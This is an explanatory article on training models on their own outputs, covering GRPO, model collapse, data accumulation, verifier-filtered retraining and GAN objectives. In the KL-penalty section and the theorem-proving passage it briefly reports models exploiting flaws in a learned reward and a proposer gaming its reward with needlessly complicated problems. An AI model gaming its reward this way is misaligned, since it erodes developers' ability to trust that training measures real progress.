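# Adversarial self-play training and how to keep it from collapsing

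## How a model can be trained on its own outputs

Self-play training improves a machine-learning model using material the model produces. The model may play games against copies of itself, write text that a second model has to tell apart from human writing, or set problems and then attempt them. In each case, its outputs become part of its next training data, and the updated model produces the next batch, in a process called a *loop*. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "self-play" slightly more narrowly, for training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. Plain retraining on a model's own outputs belongs alongside self-play because it is the simplest loop.

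Models are trained on their own outputs partly to get more data. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that high-quality human text is running out and that models could generate further training material themselves. But a model's outputs contain its mistakes, so something has to separate the good outputs from the bad. An *anchor* is anything outside the training loop that can do this and does not change as the model changes, such as a stock of real data, the rules of chess, a system that runs programs, or a proof checker.

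### Copying examples and learning from a reward

A language model is a probability distribution over outputs. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The model produces an answer by sampling from this distribution, so repeated attempts at the same prompt usually differ. A game-playing program can likewise be a distribution over moves, and an image generator is a distribution over images.

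Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to increase a chosen quantity. At each step, the trainer computes the quantity's gradient (the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest) and moves $\theta$ a short way in that direction.

Training a model to copy supplied answers maximizes the log-probability of those answers. Training it from a reward maximizes the average score of answers the model samples itself, with the scores coming from inside or outside the training loop. Because a reward only grades the model's own outputs and doesn't show it a correct one, the model must already produce correct answers occasionally before training can reinforce them.

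Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese company DeepSeek, pointed out in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that both kinds of learning fit one formula. Leaving aside how they average over tokens, each update is the average of

$$c(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

over some source of answers. For copying, the source is a dataset and the coefficient $c$ is always 1. For learning from a reward, the source is the model and $c$ depends on the score. A negative $c$ makes the answer less likely.

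The formula also shows why unsorted outputs are such poor training material. Suppose the answers come from the model itself and every coefficient is 1. The average update is then

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Any finite batch will differ from this average by chance, so training still changes the model, but in no useful direction. Over many rounds, these random changes can contribute to *model collapse*, in which the model loses rare cases and variety, and then quality. To change the model in a consistent direction, the trainer has to score the answers, select among them, mix in outside data, or change how the model samples. Chen and colleagues cite an example of the last option, a method that improves code generation by training the model to imitate samples it drew under altered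 sampling settings, without a checker. It is not yet known how far such gains can go.

### The policy gradient and its group-relative form

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards, uses the name *policy* for the distribution $\pi_\theta$. The *policy gradient* is the gradient of the policy's average reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

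Here $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the baseline $b$ is any number that does not depend on which answer came up. Because of the zero sum above, subtracting $b$ leaves the average update unchanged, but a good choice of $b$ makes individual updates much less noisy. For example, if a model averages 0.9 on some prompt and $b$ is set to 0.9, an answer that earns 1 is made slightly more likely, while an answer that earns 0 is pushed down much more strongly. The difference $R(y) - b$ is the simplest form of the answer's *advantage*. The formula does not use the gradient of the reward, so a proof checker that returns only yes or no can supply the reward.

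The remaining choice is where the baseline comes from. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), typically trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, does away with that network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. With $\mu$ for the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, answer $i$ gets the advantage

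$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Take four answers to one mathematics problem, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, so the deviations are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each squared deviation is 0.25, their average is 0.25, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update then raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers it for every token in the other two. (Some code divides the squared deviations by $G-1$ instead of $G$. The advantages then come out at about ±0.87, which for a fixed group size amounts to a slightly smaller step.)

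Applying one number to every token is crude because it reinforces faulty steps when the final answer is correct. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) makes this criticism but also calls GRPO the current standard for training on checkable rewards.

Had all four answers been right, or all four wrong, every deviation would have been zero and the group would have contributed nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how the contribution depends on the split. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update for that prompt equals

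$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average gradients of log-probability for the correct and the incorrect answers. For two correct out of four the factor is 0.5, for one out of four it is about 0.43, and for none or all it is zero. A group comes out unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving the problem. At $p = 0.5$ and four answers that is one group in eight. At $p = 0.05$ it is about four in five. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for the common group size of eight.

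A model learns from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As it improves, it learns from fewer of the easier problems in a fixed set, and it may still learn nothing from the hardest. This is a major reason to have a model write new problems at the right difficulty.

Practitioners disagree about whether to divide by $\sigma$. The division gives extra weight to lopsided groups. For example, with one correct answer in four, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division to remove this bias. The drawback, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is less weight on hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

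Training is *on-policy* when the answers used for an update come from the current model, not an earlier version. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to copy its own correct answers, drawn from either the starting model or the current one. Both sources worked about equally well early on, but answers from the current model worked clearly better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point.

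A *KL penalty* subtracts from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The usual reason for adding it, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a model trained only to maximise a learned reward may exploit that reward's errors. The penalty limits how far the model moves but gives no information about which answers are right. In the iterative version of GRPO, Shao and colleagues reset the reference to the current model at each round, so the penalty limits drift within a round but not over the whole run. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent recipes omit the penalty.

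### Four loops

The update rule works the same way whether or not the rewards are accurate. The loops differ mostly in what the model generates and where the score comes from. In the second loop in the table, a *generator* is trained to produce outputs that pass for real data, and a *discriminator* learns to tell the two apart. In the last loop, a *proposer* sets problems and a *solver* attempts them. A *verifier* decides whether each attempt is correct, and the *pass rate* is the share of attempts that are correct.

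| Loop | What the model generates | What scores it | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on one's own outputs | Text, images or worked answers for the next round of training | Nothing, or a filter that keeps some outputs | Real data in the mix, or a checker behind the filter; sometimes none |
| Generator against discriminator | Samples that should pass for real data or for a teacher model's outputs | The discriminator, which trains alongside the generator | The real or teacher samples |
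| Player against copies of itself | Moves, and so whole games | The result of each game | The rules of the game |
| Proposer with solver | Problems, and attempts to solve them | The verifier scores attempts; the solver's pass rate usually helps to score problems | A program executor or proof checker; in some designs also a fixed set of problems from outside |

The anchor constrains training to a different degree in each row. The rules of chess determine the result of every finished game. Real images affect the generator only through a discriminator that is itself still learning. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. A proposer–solver loop can run without any anchor if the "verifier" only checks whether the model's answers agree with one another.

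### From checkers to language models

The approach is nearly as old as machine learning. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a program could learn to beat its author at checkers after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a backgammon network that began with random parameters and chose the moves for both sides. After 200,000 games it roughly matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games, and a later version with hand-designed inputs lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), the original generator–discriminator loop. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone and overtook the strongest existing programs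 at chess, shogi and Go. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces the proposer–solver loop to work from the same period, in which one agent set goals for another in navigation and control tasks. Later methods applied these ideas to language models. SPIN (2024) trains a model against its previous version, and Absolute Zero and R-Zero (2025) derive both proposer and solver from one base model without human-written problems.

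All of this work raises the question of what a training loop needs for its outputs to improve the next model. Samuel had already found part of the answer. His program adjusted most of its scoring rule by itself, but he fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term by hand so that having more pieces than the opponent always counted as good. Samuel wrote that with the sign reversed, the program would only get better and better at "give-away" checkers. The learning procedure would still have worked, but it would have made the program worse at ordinary checkers.

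Self-play can fail even with a correct goal. Tesauro thought that dice were part of the reason for his success, because they forced the network through a wide range of positions. He warned that in a game without chance, a program might visit only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that looks fine when the program plays itself. He pointed to earlier cases in checkers and Go.

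Training a language model on its own outputs often helps for a while and then stops helping. Yu and colleagues trained two mathematics models over several rounds on answers that the models themselves had labelled as correct. By the third round, average benchmark scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for the smaller model and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the larger one. Further rounds added little or did harm. The researchers suggest that this happens because errors in the labels build up.

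Reliable labels would remove that problem, but loops with reliable labels also stall. Bailey and colleagues work with formal theorem proving, where a proof checker examines every proof. They argue that over long runs the proposer learns to earn its reward by posing needlessly complicated problems, and the solver stops improving even though every proof is graded correctly.

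## When retraining on one's own outputs degrades a model

Plain retraining on a model's own outputs uses no opponent and no reward. A more elaborate design is worth using only if it performs better than this baseline.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

The simplest useful example starts from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$. We draw $n$ samples from it and fit a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, taking the samples' average as the new mean and their average squared distance from that mean as the new variance. We then draw $n$ samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and repeat.

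The fitted variance comes out slightly too small on average. No point lies closer to the samples, in total squared distance, than their own average, so distances from it are a little shorter than distances from the true mean. The shortfall is one part in $n$, and it compounds:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_t^2] = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^t \sigma_0^2.$$

With $n = 100$, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and under 1% after 500. Unusual values disappear first. When 37% of the variance remains, the standard deviation is about 0.6 times the original. If the mean has not moved, the share of draws more than two original standard deviations from it has fallen from about 1 in 22 to about 1 in 1,000.

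The mean moves, though, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by chance. These differences add up to an expected squared distance from the starting mean of $\sigma_0^2\,[1 - (1-1/n)^t]$, which is exactly the variance the curve has lost. In the long run the model becomes a narrow spike, typically about one original standard deviation from the starting mean.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes each fit unbiased, but the variance still collapses in the long run. In this version, which Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyze in *Position*, the expected squared distance between the fitted distribution and the original also grows without bound because the mean wanders.

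The variance vanishes in nearly every run even though each fit is unbiased. The average over many runs stays constant only because a few runs with enormous variance offset the shrinkage in the others. With $n = 100$, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations. Under maximum likelihood, the average falls to 37% and the median to about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for defining collapse by what happens almost surely in a single run, since developers of large models train one sequence of models and averaging over many would be too expensive.

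### From bell curves to generative models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the first well-known demonstration of this degradation in learned generative models, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that "indiscriminate" training on model outputs makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, and they described the damage as irreversible. They showed the effect in language models, mixtures of normal distributions, and variational autoencoders, which learn to compress data into short codes and rebuild it.

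In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then trained each generation on the previous one's output. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model assigns more probability to real text. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Later generations also produced text that the original model would never have written.

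*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarizes the three sources of error that Shumailov and colleagues identified. A finite sample misses part of the distribution, the model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit. The bell curve has only the sampling error, while real models can have all three.

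Sampling error is easiest to see in a model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of outcomes, such as words. In each generation, samples are drawn from the model, and each outcome's new probability is set to its share of the sample. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of missing from a sample of 1,000, and once it is missing, it cannot reappear in later generations. Eventually only one outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability, as Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

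Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to $D$ times the entropy of the starting distribution, a measure of its variety. Public text runs to about a quadrillion tokens, so under this model developers could train trillions of generations before noticing the onset of total collapse. The calculation is much less reassuring for a self-training loop, which may train on only a few thousand self-made examples per round. Rare outcomes also vanish long before only one outcome remains.

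### Replacing old data or adding to it

The loops described so far discard each batch after one use. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the trainer keeps the real data and every later batch. They extended an existing analysis of linear regression, where the answer can be calculated exactly.

The loop starts with $T$ real examples. Each pairs an input $x$, which is a list of $d$ numbers, with a label $y = x \cdot w^* + \text{noise}$, where $w^*$ is the true rule and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares gives a first estimate $\hat w_1$ of $w^*$. The loop then relabels the same inputs using $\hat w_1$, adds fresh noise to the labels, and fits again.

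Let $e_i$ be the error that round $i$'s noise would cause in a fit to that round's batch alone. Its expected squared size is the same every round:

$$V = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

If each batch replaces the last, each generation's estimate is the previous estimate plus a new error, so $\hat w_n = \hat w_{n-1} + e_n$. The errors are independent, so their expected squared sizes add. Each error contributes $V$, which makes the test error $nV$ after $n$ generations.

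If the batches accumulate, generation $n$ trains on $n$ batches that all share the same inputs. Least squares on such a stack returns the average of the fits to the separate batches. The first $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, because that is how the previous model arose. The new batch, labelled by $\hat w_{n-1}$, gives $\hat w_{n-1} + e_n$ on its own. Therefore

$$\hat w_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1} + (\hat w_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat w_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}.$$

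The noise from round $i$ has weight $1/i$, so it adds $V/i^2$ to the squared error. These contributions add up to $V(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots)$, which never exceeds $V\pi^2/6$, or about $1.64V$.

Part of the advantage could come simply from having more data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore also considered a loop that discards the old batches but draws $i$ times as many samples in round $i$. Its error grows without limit, but only with the logarithm of the number of generations.

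| Training data for generation $n$ | Test error | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | $V \cdot n$ | $100\,V$ |
| Latest model's outputs only, $n$ times as many | $V\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n)$ | about $5.2\,V$ |
| Real data and all batches so far | $V\,(1 + \tfrac14 + \dots + \tfrac1{n^2})$ | about $1.6\,V$ |

Even with accumulation, the first model is still the best one. Keeping old data limits the damage but produces no improvement.

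Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same pattern in neural networks. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on a corpus of simple children's stories, starting a fresh model each generation. Error on held-out stories rose when each new batch of generated stories replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the new batch was added to it. The models trained on accumulated data also took more training steps, which may explain some of the decreases. A model that generates molecular shapes gave similar results over eight generations. For variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces lost details such as glasses but still varied in broader features such as gender.

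### Why the studies disagree

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion from a closely related linear model. They mixed real examples with synthetic ones whose labels follow a slightly different rule. If $p$ is the synthetic share and $c^2$ measures the mismatch between the two rules, the test error with plenty of data is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

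where $n$ is now the total number of training examples. More data shrinks only the first term. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $c^2 = 1$. A training set that is 10% synthetic can never get below an error of 0.01, which real data alone would reach at 10,000 examples and then keep improving on. With 1% synthetic data the floor is 0.0001, and it hardly matters until the training set approaches a million examples.

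Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't make them useful in this model, because the best weight for them goes to zero as the data grows. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models are usually harmed more when the mismatch is large, although the trend can reverse once a model has enough parameters to fit every training example. In their tests on handwritten digits, synthetic data slowed improvement and eventually stopped it. It also slowed improvement in GPT-2 language models, but there the eventual plateau is predicted, not observed.

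The two papers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues fix the amount of real data and ask whether the error grows without bound. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the synthetic share and the mismatch, let the whole training set grow, and compare it with an equally large set of real examples. Both conclusions can hold for the same loop. After $n$ accumulated generations, the training set has $nT$ examples, and that many real ones would reduce the error to roughly $V/n$. The loop's error stays between $V$ and $1.64V$, which counts as collapse under Dohmatob's definition but not under Gerstgrasser's. The formulas also roughly agree. A first model fitted to $T$ real examples produces labels with a mismatch of about $V$, and with $p$ near 1 the floor $p^2c^2$ is also about $V$.

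Researchers often mean different things by "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Three are based on error on real data, which must rise sharply, rise at all, or grow without limit. The other five are vanishing variance, a weaker return on additional data, the loss or blurring of whole kinds of output, the loss of rare cases, and the appearance of outputs that the real data would never contain. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

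For models trained on web text, Schaeffer and colleagues expect some loss of rare cases and variety, but no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper. They assume that real data stays in the training set, which is often not true in a self-training loop and is not true by design in on-policy training. Someone building such a loop therefore can't rely on their forecast and needs either retained data or some form of selection.

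### Self-training at 7 and 13 billion parameters

Much of the early evidence came from very small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, 2026) noticed that studies reporting collapse usually combined small models with unselected text, while studies reporting improvement used strong models, crafted prompts and filters. To separate these factors, they ran self-training without crafted prompts or filters on OLMo-2, a family of capable language models with published training data. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then trained on them.

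The models slowly got worse. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated its training text without a prompt, its average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 59.5, then 58.9, then 58.6. The 13-billion-parameter model fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Neither starting each text with 3 or 64 tokens of real text nor filtering the outputs by perplexity produced a gain. In a control run, a billion tokens of curated real text raised the smaller model to 60.6 and left the larger one at 65.3, so the training settings probably didn't cause the decline.

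A slow decline is plausible if training on unselected samples changes the model mostly at random, since random changes to a well-tuned model tend to hurt it a little. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would continue, level off or accelerate.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of training with Llama-2 and Mistral models of 7 billion parameters. For each generation, they fine-tuned the same base model on 50,000 passages from the generation before, so only the data carried errors forward. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns retained 32% of its original entropy, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences such as "it was Mary who left" disappeared early, while plain subject–verb–object sentences survived. Irregular verbs became regular, with "wrung" turning into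 "wringed" by the third generation.

Guo and colleagues measured how closely similarity of meaning goes with similarity of grammatical form. In the Llama-2 runs, this score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation three, then fell to 0.31 by generation ten, so a study that ended at generation three would have found only improvement. The score also rose and then fell when the runs started from artificially regular text, which counts against the explanation that the early generations were only cleaning up messy data.

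They then compared two filters that each kept 70% of the passages. Random selection didn't help, and the final score was 0.33. The other filter used a larger Llama-2 model to score passages on whether a reader could answer questions from them, whether their statements were consistent, and whether a summary preserved their meaning. With this task-based filter the final score was 0.48, so the criterion for discarding passages mattered. The filter didn't stop every kind of drift. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without filtering.

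Xie and Hu list warning signs that a trainer can monitor: common tokens gain probability, entropy falls, outputs contain fewer distinct word sequences, and performance on rare cases drops early. In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) propose turning outputs into vectors and computing a determinant that shrinks as the vectors crowd into fewer directions. A diversity score can't replace testing the model, because Nakamura and colleagues found no consistent relation between the diversity of the synthetic text and benchmark performance.

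*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) gives a theoretical result that helps explain why it matters to know where data came from. The paper studies a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid strings one at a time. A learner must eventually produce only valid strings it has not yet seen. In this version, the adversary may also replay the learner's earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

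The effect of replay, or training on one's own outputs, depends on how strong a guarantee the learner has to meet. If a fixed number of examples would suffice for every language in the collection, replay changes neither whether the learner can succeed nor how many examples it needs. The learner can restrict its outputs at the start and ignore repetitions of them until it has enough outside examples. If the required number may differ between languages, replay can make success impossible even for a countable collection, one whose languages can be numbered one by one. If the learner only has to succeed eventually, after seeing every valid string, replay does no harm for countable collections but can make success impossible for larger ones. If the learner has to name a whole language contained in the true one, replay can make success impossible even for a finite collection.

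A string that matches an earlier output might be a copy of that output or real evidence, so a data-cleaning filter that ignores all such strings can discard real evidence too. A self-training loop has an advantage because the trainer generated the synthetic data and can label it. These are worst-case results and don't predict how quickly an actual language model would degrade.

### The objection that nothing new can come out

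There is a more general argument against training on one's own outputs, and it rests on the *data processing inequality*. Let $X$ be the source of the real data, $D$ the dataset drawn from it, $Z$ the model trained on $D$, and $Z'$ the next model, trained only on outputs of $Z$. Mutual information, written $I(X;Z)$, measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If each step depends only on the one before, then

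$$I(X; Z') \le I(X; Z) \le I(X; D).$$

Rewriting, resampling or retraining cannot increase the information the chain contains about the source $X$. Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers carry no information about $X$.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) accepts the inequality but points out that it covers only closed chains. Information can also reach the model through a verifier, an environment or a fixed reference that depends on $X$. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is far more sceptical of self-improvement but sets a similar requirement. It argues that a model does not improve by matching its own output distribution, and that a credible system must judge proposed changes by a criterion other than reproducing its current outputs.

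Selecting among a model's own outputs adds information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in eight, and an outside checker rejects every wrong answer. Training on the accepted answers moves the model toward a distribution $q(y) = \pi(y)/p$ over correct answers only, where $\pi$ is the model's original distribution and $p = 1/8$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ to $q$ is $\log_2(1/p) = 3$ bits. Although the model wrote the accepted answers, this information comes from the checker's selection of which ones to keep. As with unanimous groups in GRPO, a model that is always right or never right gains nothing.

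A model can improve by training on its own proofs once a checker has verified them, even though the axioms already determine which proofs are valid. A new proof would give no new information to a reasoner with unlimited computation, but a real model has limited computation and can learn from examples that make implicit consequences usable. AlphaZero similarly learned to play chess starting from the rules. Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to derive such consequences, and some researchers try to measure information in a way that does.

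A model can benefit from outside information or from additional computation on the information it already has. When it checks its own answers without an outside reference, it can benefit only from the additional computation.

### When checking is easier than producing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much self-checking can contribute. Their *generation–verification gap* compares answers before and after selection:

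$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of answers from model $f$, and $J(f_g)$ is the average quality after verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when checking its answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong, so 64% of accepted answers are correct and the gap, $J(f_g) - J(f)$, is 24 percentage points. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, the gap would be zero however much data it filtered.

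Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of base models. On mathematics, the smallest models had little or no gap, even when they solved a fair number of problems. Among larger models, the gap relative to the remaining room for improvement grew with pretraining compute when the verification method was reliable. The gap also grew with a stronger verifier, but it shrank with a stronger answering model because that model's mistakes were harder to spot.

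The task mattered as much as the model. On trivia questions the gap stayed below one point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered only 41% correctly. Checking a remembered fact requires the same memory as producing it. On 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, even though anyone who knows the rules can check a completed grid quickly. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 9% of puzzles, and selection raised that by 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. Selection helps only when the model itself can check the answers, even if the task is easy to check in principle. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size at which self-checking starts to work may well have changed.

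When Song and colleagues repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some of the first-round gain came from learning the required answer format. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models fail to identify rare correct answers and settle on wrong ones. Improvement stalled at about the same point as in Yu and colleagues' experiments with self-labelled answers.

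### Where retraining with a verifier ends up

With an outside verifier to select its training data, a model trained on synthetic examples can outperform the model that generated them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested this on arithmetic with up to 10 million synthetic examples, 50 times as many as the original model had trained on. Without verification, the new model did worse than the original. It improved steadily as selection got better. On a scale where 0.5 means random selection and 1 means a perfect verifier, the new model overtook the original at around 0.6, so even a fairly unreliable verifier was useful.

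That experiment covers one round of selection, while *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses many. The paper returns to linear regression and gives the verifier its own approximate estimate of the true rule $\theta^*$, centred on some $\theta_c$. The verifier accepts a synthetic example only if its label is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts, and the next model trains on the accepted examples.

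Without a verifier, each round reproduces the previous model plus noise, as in the replacement loop. Adding a verifier also pulls the model a fraction of the way toward $\theta_c$ each round. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise shrinks to zero and the model converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same point.

The effect of retraining depends on where the verifier is centred. Suppose the truth is 0 on a single axis, the model starts at 1, and each round closes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's centre. With a centre at 0, the model approaches the truth. With a centre at 0.2, it improves and then levels off with an error of 0.2. With a centre at −0.2, it passes almost exactly through the truth after eight rounds and then gets worse, its error rising towards 0.2. If the model instead starts at 0.1 and the verifier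 is centred at 0.5, retraining makes it worse from the first round. Early gains therefore don't show that a verifier is accurate enough for a long run.

Yi and colleagues found similar behaviour in image generation. They trained a variational autoencoder on 500 real images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on the tenth of its outputs that a discriminator rated most realistic. After 40 rounds with the strongest discriminator, the autoencoder's best score on a standard measure of image quality was 21.17, where lower is better. A model trained directly on 60,000 real images scored 17.56. The autoencoder improved greatly over its starting point, but the discriminator had been trained on those 60,000 images, so its selections were still bringing information from real data into the loop. With discriminators trained on fewer real images, the autoencoder's performance plateaued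 early or declined.

In a test on news summaries, a language model with 135 million parameters also improved at first and then levelled off. The verifier kept the summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Without filtering, the model's scores fluctuated around their starting level.

The theory assumes that one true rule exists and measures quality as distance from it, so it doesn't account for variety. In the digit experiment, Yi and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to starting with 500 images, which limited the model's range, and partly to the discriminator, which rejected hard-to-draw forms more often. A better verifier would address only the second problem. Even a perfect verifier can choose only among the outputs it receives, so it can't restore a kind of output that the model no longer produces.

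## Setting up a game between a generator and a discriminator

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator filters the generator's outputs and also provides a gradient that shows how to change each one to look more like real data. This gradient can move the generator toward kinds of output it has never produced. However, the discriminator has to keep training, because the generator would soon exploit the errors of a fixed one, and two networks that train against each other may never converge.

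### The objective and its solution

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, defined the game with a single formula. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output $G(z)$, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it is real. The discriminator maximizes, and the generator minimizes,

$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

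The trainer alternates between the two networks. It takes one or more steps adjusting $D$ to raise $V$ on a batch of real and generated images, then one step adjusting $G$ to lower $V$.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment and produces images with distribution $p_g$. An image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to $V$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best discriminator:

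$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

For an image three times as likely under the data as under the generator, $D^*$ is 0.75.

Now let $m = (p_{\text{data}}+p_g)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1-D^* = p_g/2m$. Putting these into $V$ turns each term into a Kullback–Leibler divergence from $m$, minus $\log 2$:

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,m) + \mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,m).$$

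The two divergences add up to twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. The generator therefore minimizes its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real data when it plays against the best discriminator. At the optimum, the generator reproduces the data distribution, and the discriminator returns ½ for every image.

The real samples, which anchor this loop, appear only in the first term of $V$. That term does not contain $G$, so the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradient.

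In practice, the generator uses a different loss. The discriminator computes $D(x) = \sigma(s(x))$, where $s(x)$ is its raw score, or *logit*, and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts that score into a probability. Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's output, so $D(G(z))$ might be 0.01. The gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the score then has size $D$, or 0.01, so the generator learns almost nothing when its output is worst. Goodfellow's group therefore recommended that the generator maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The gradient of this *non-saturating loss* has size $1-D$, or 0.99, and the solution of the game stays the same.

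Both losses need a gradient from the discriminator's score back to the generated image. This is possible because pixel values are continuous. Words are discrete, so a text discriminator's score usually has to be used as a reward instead.

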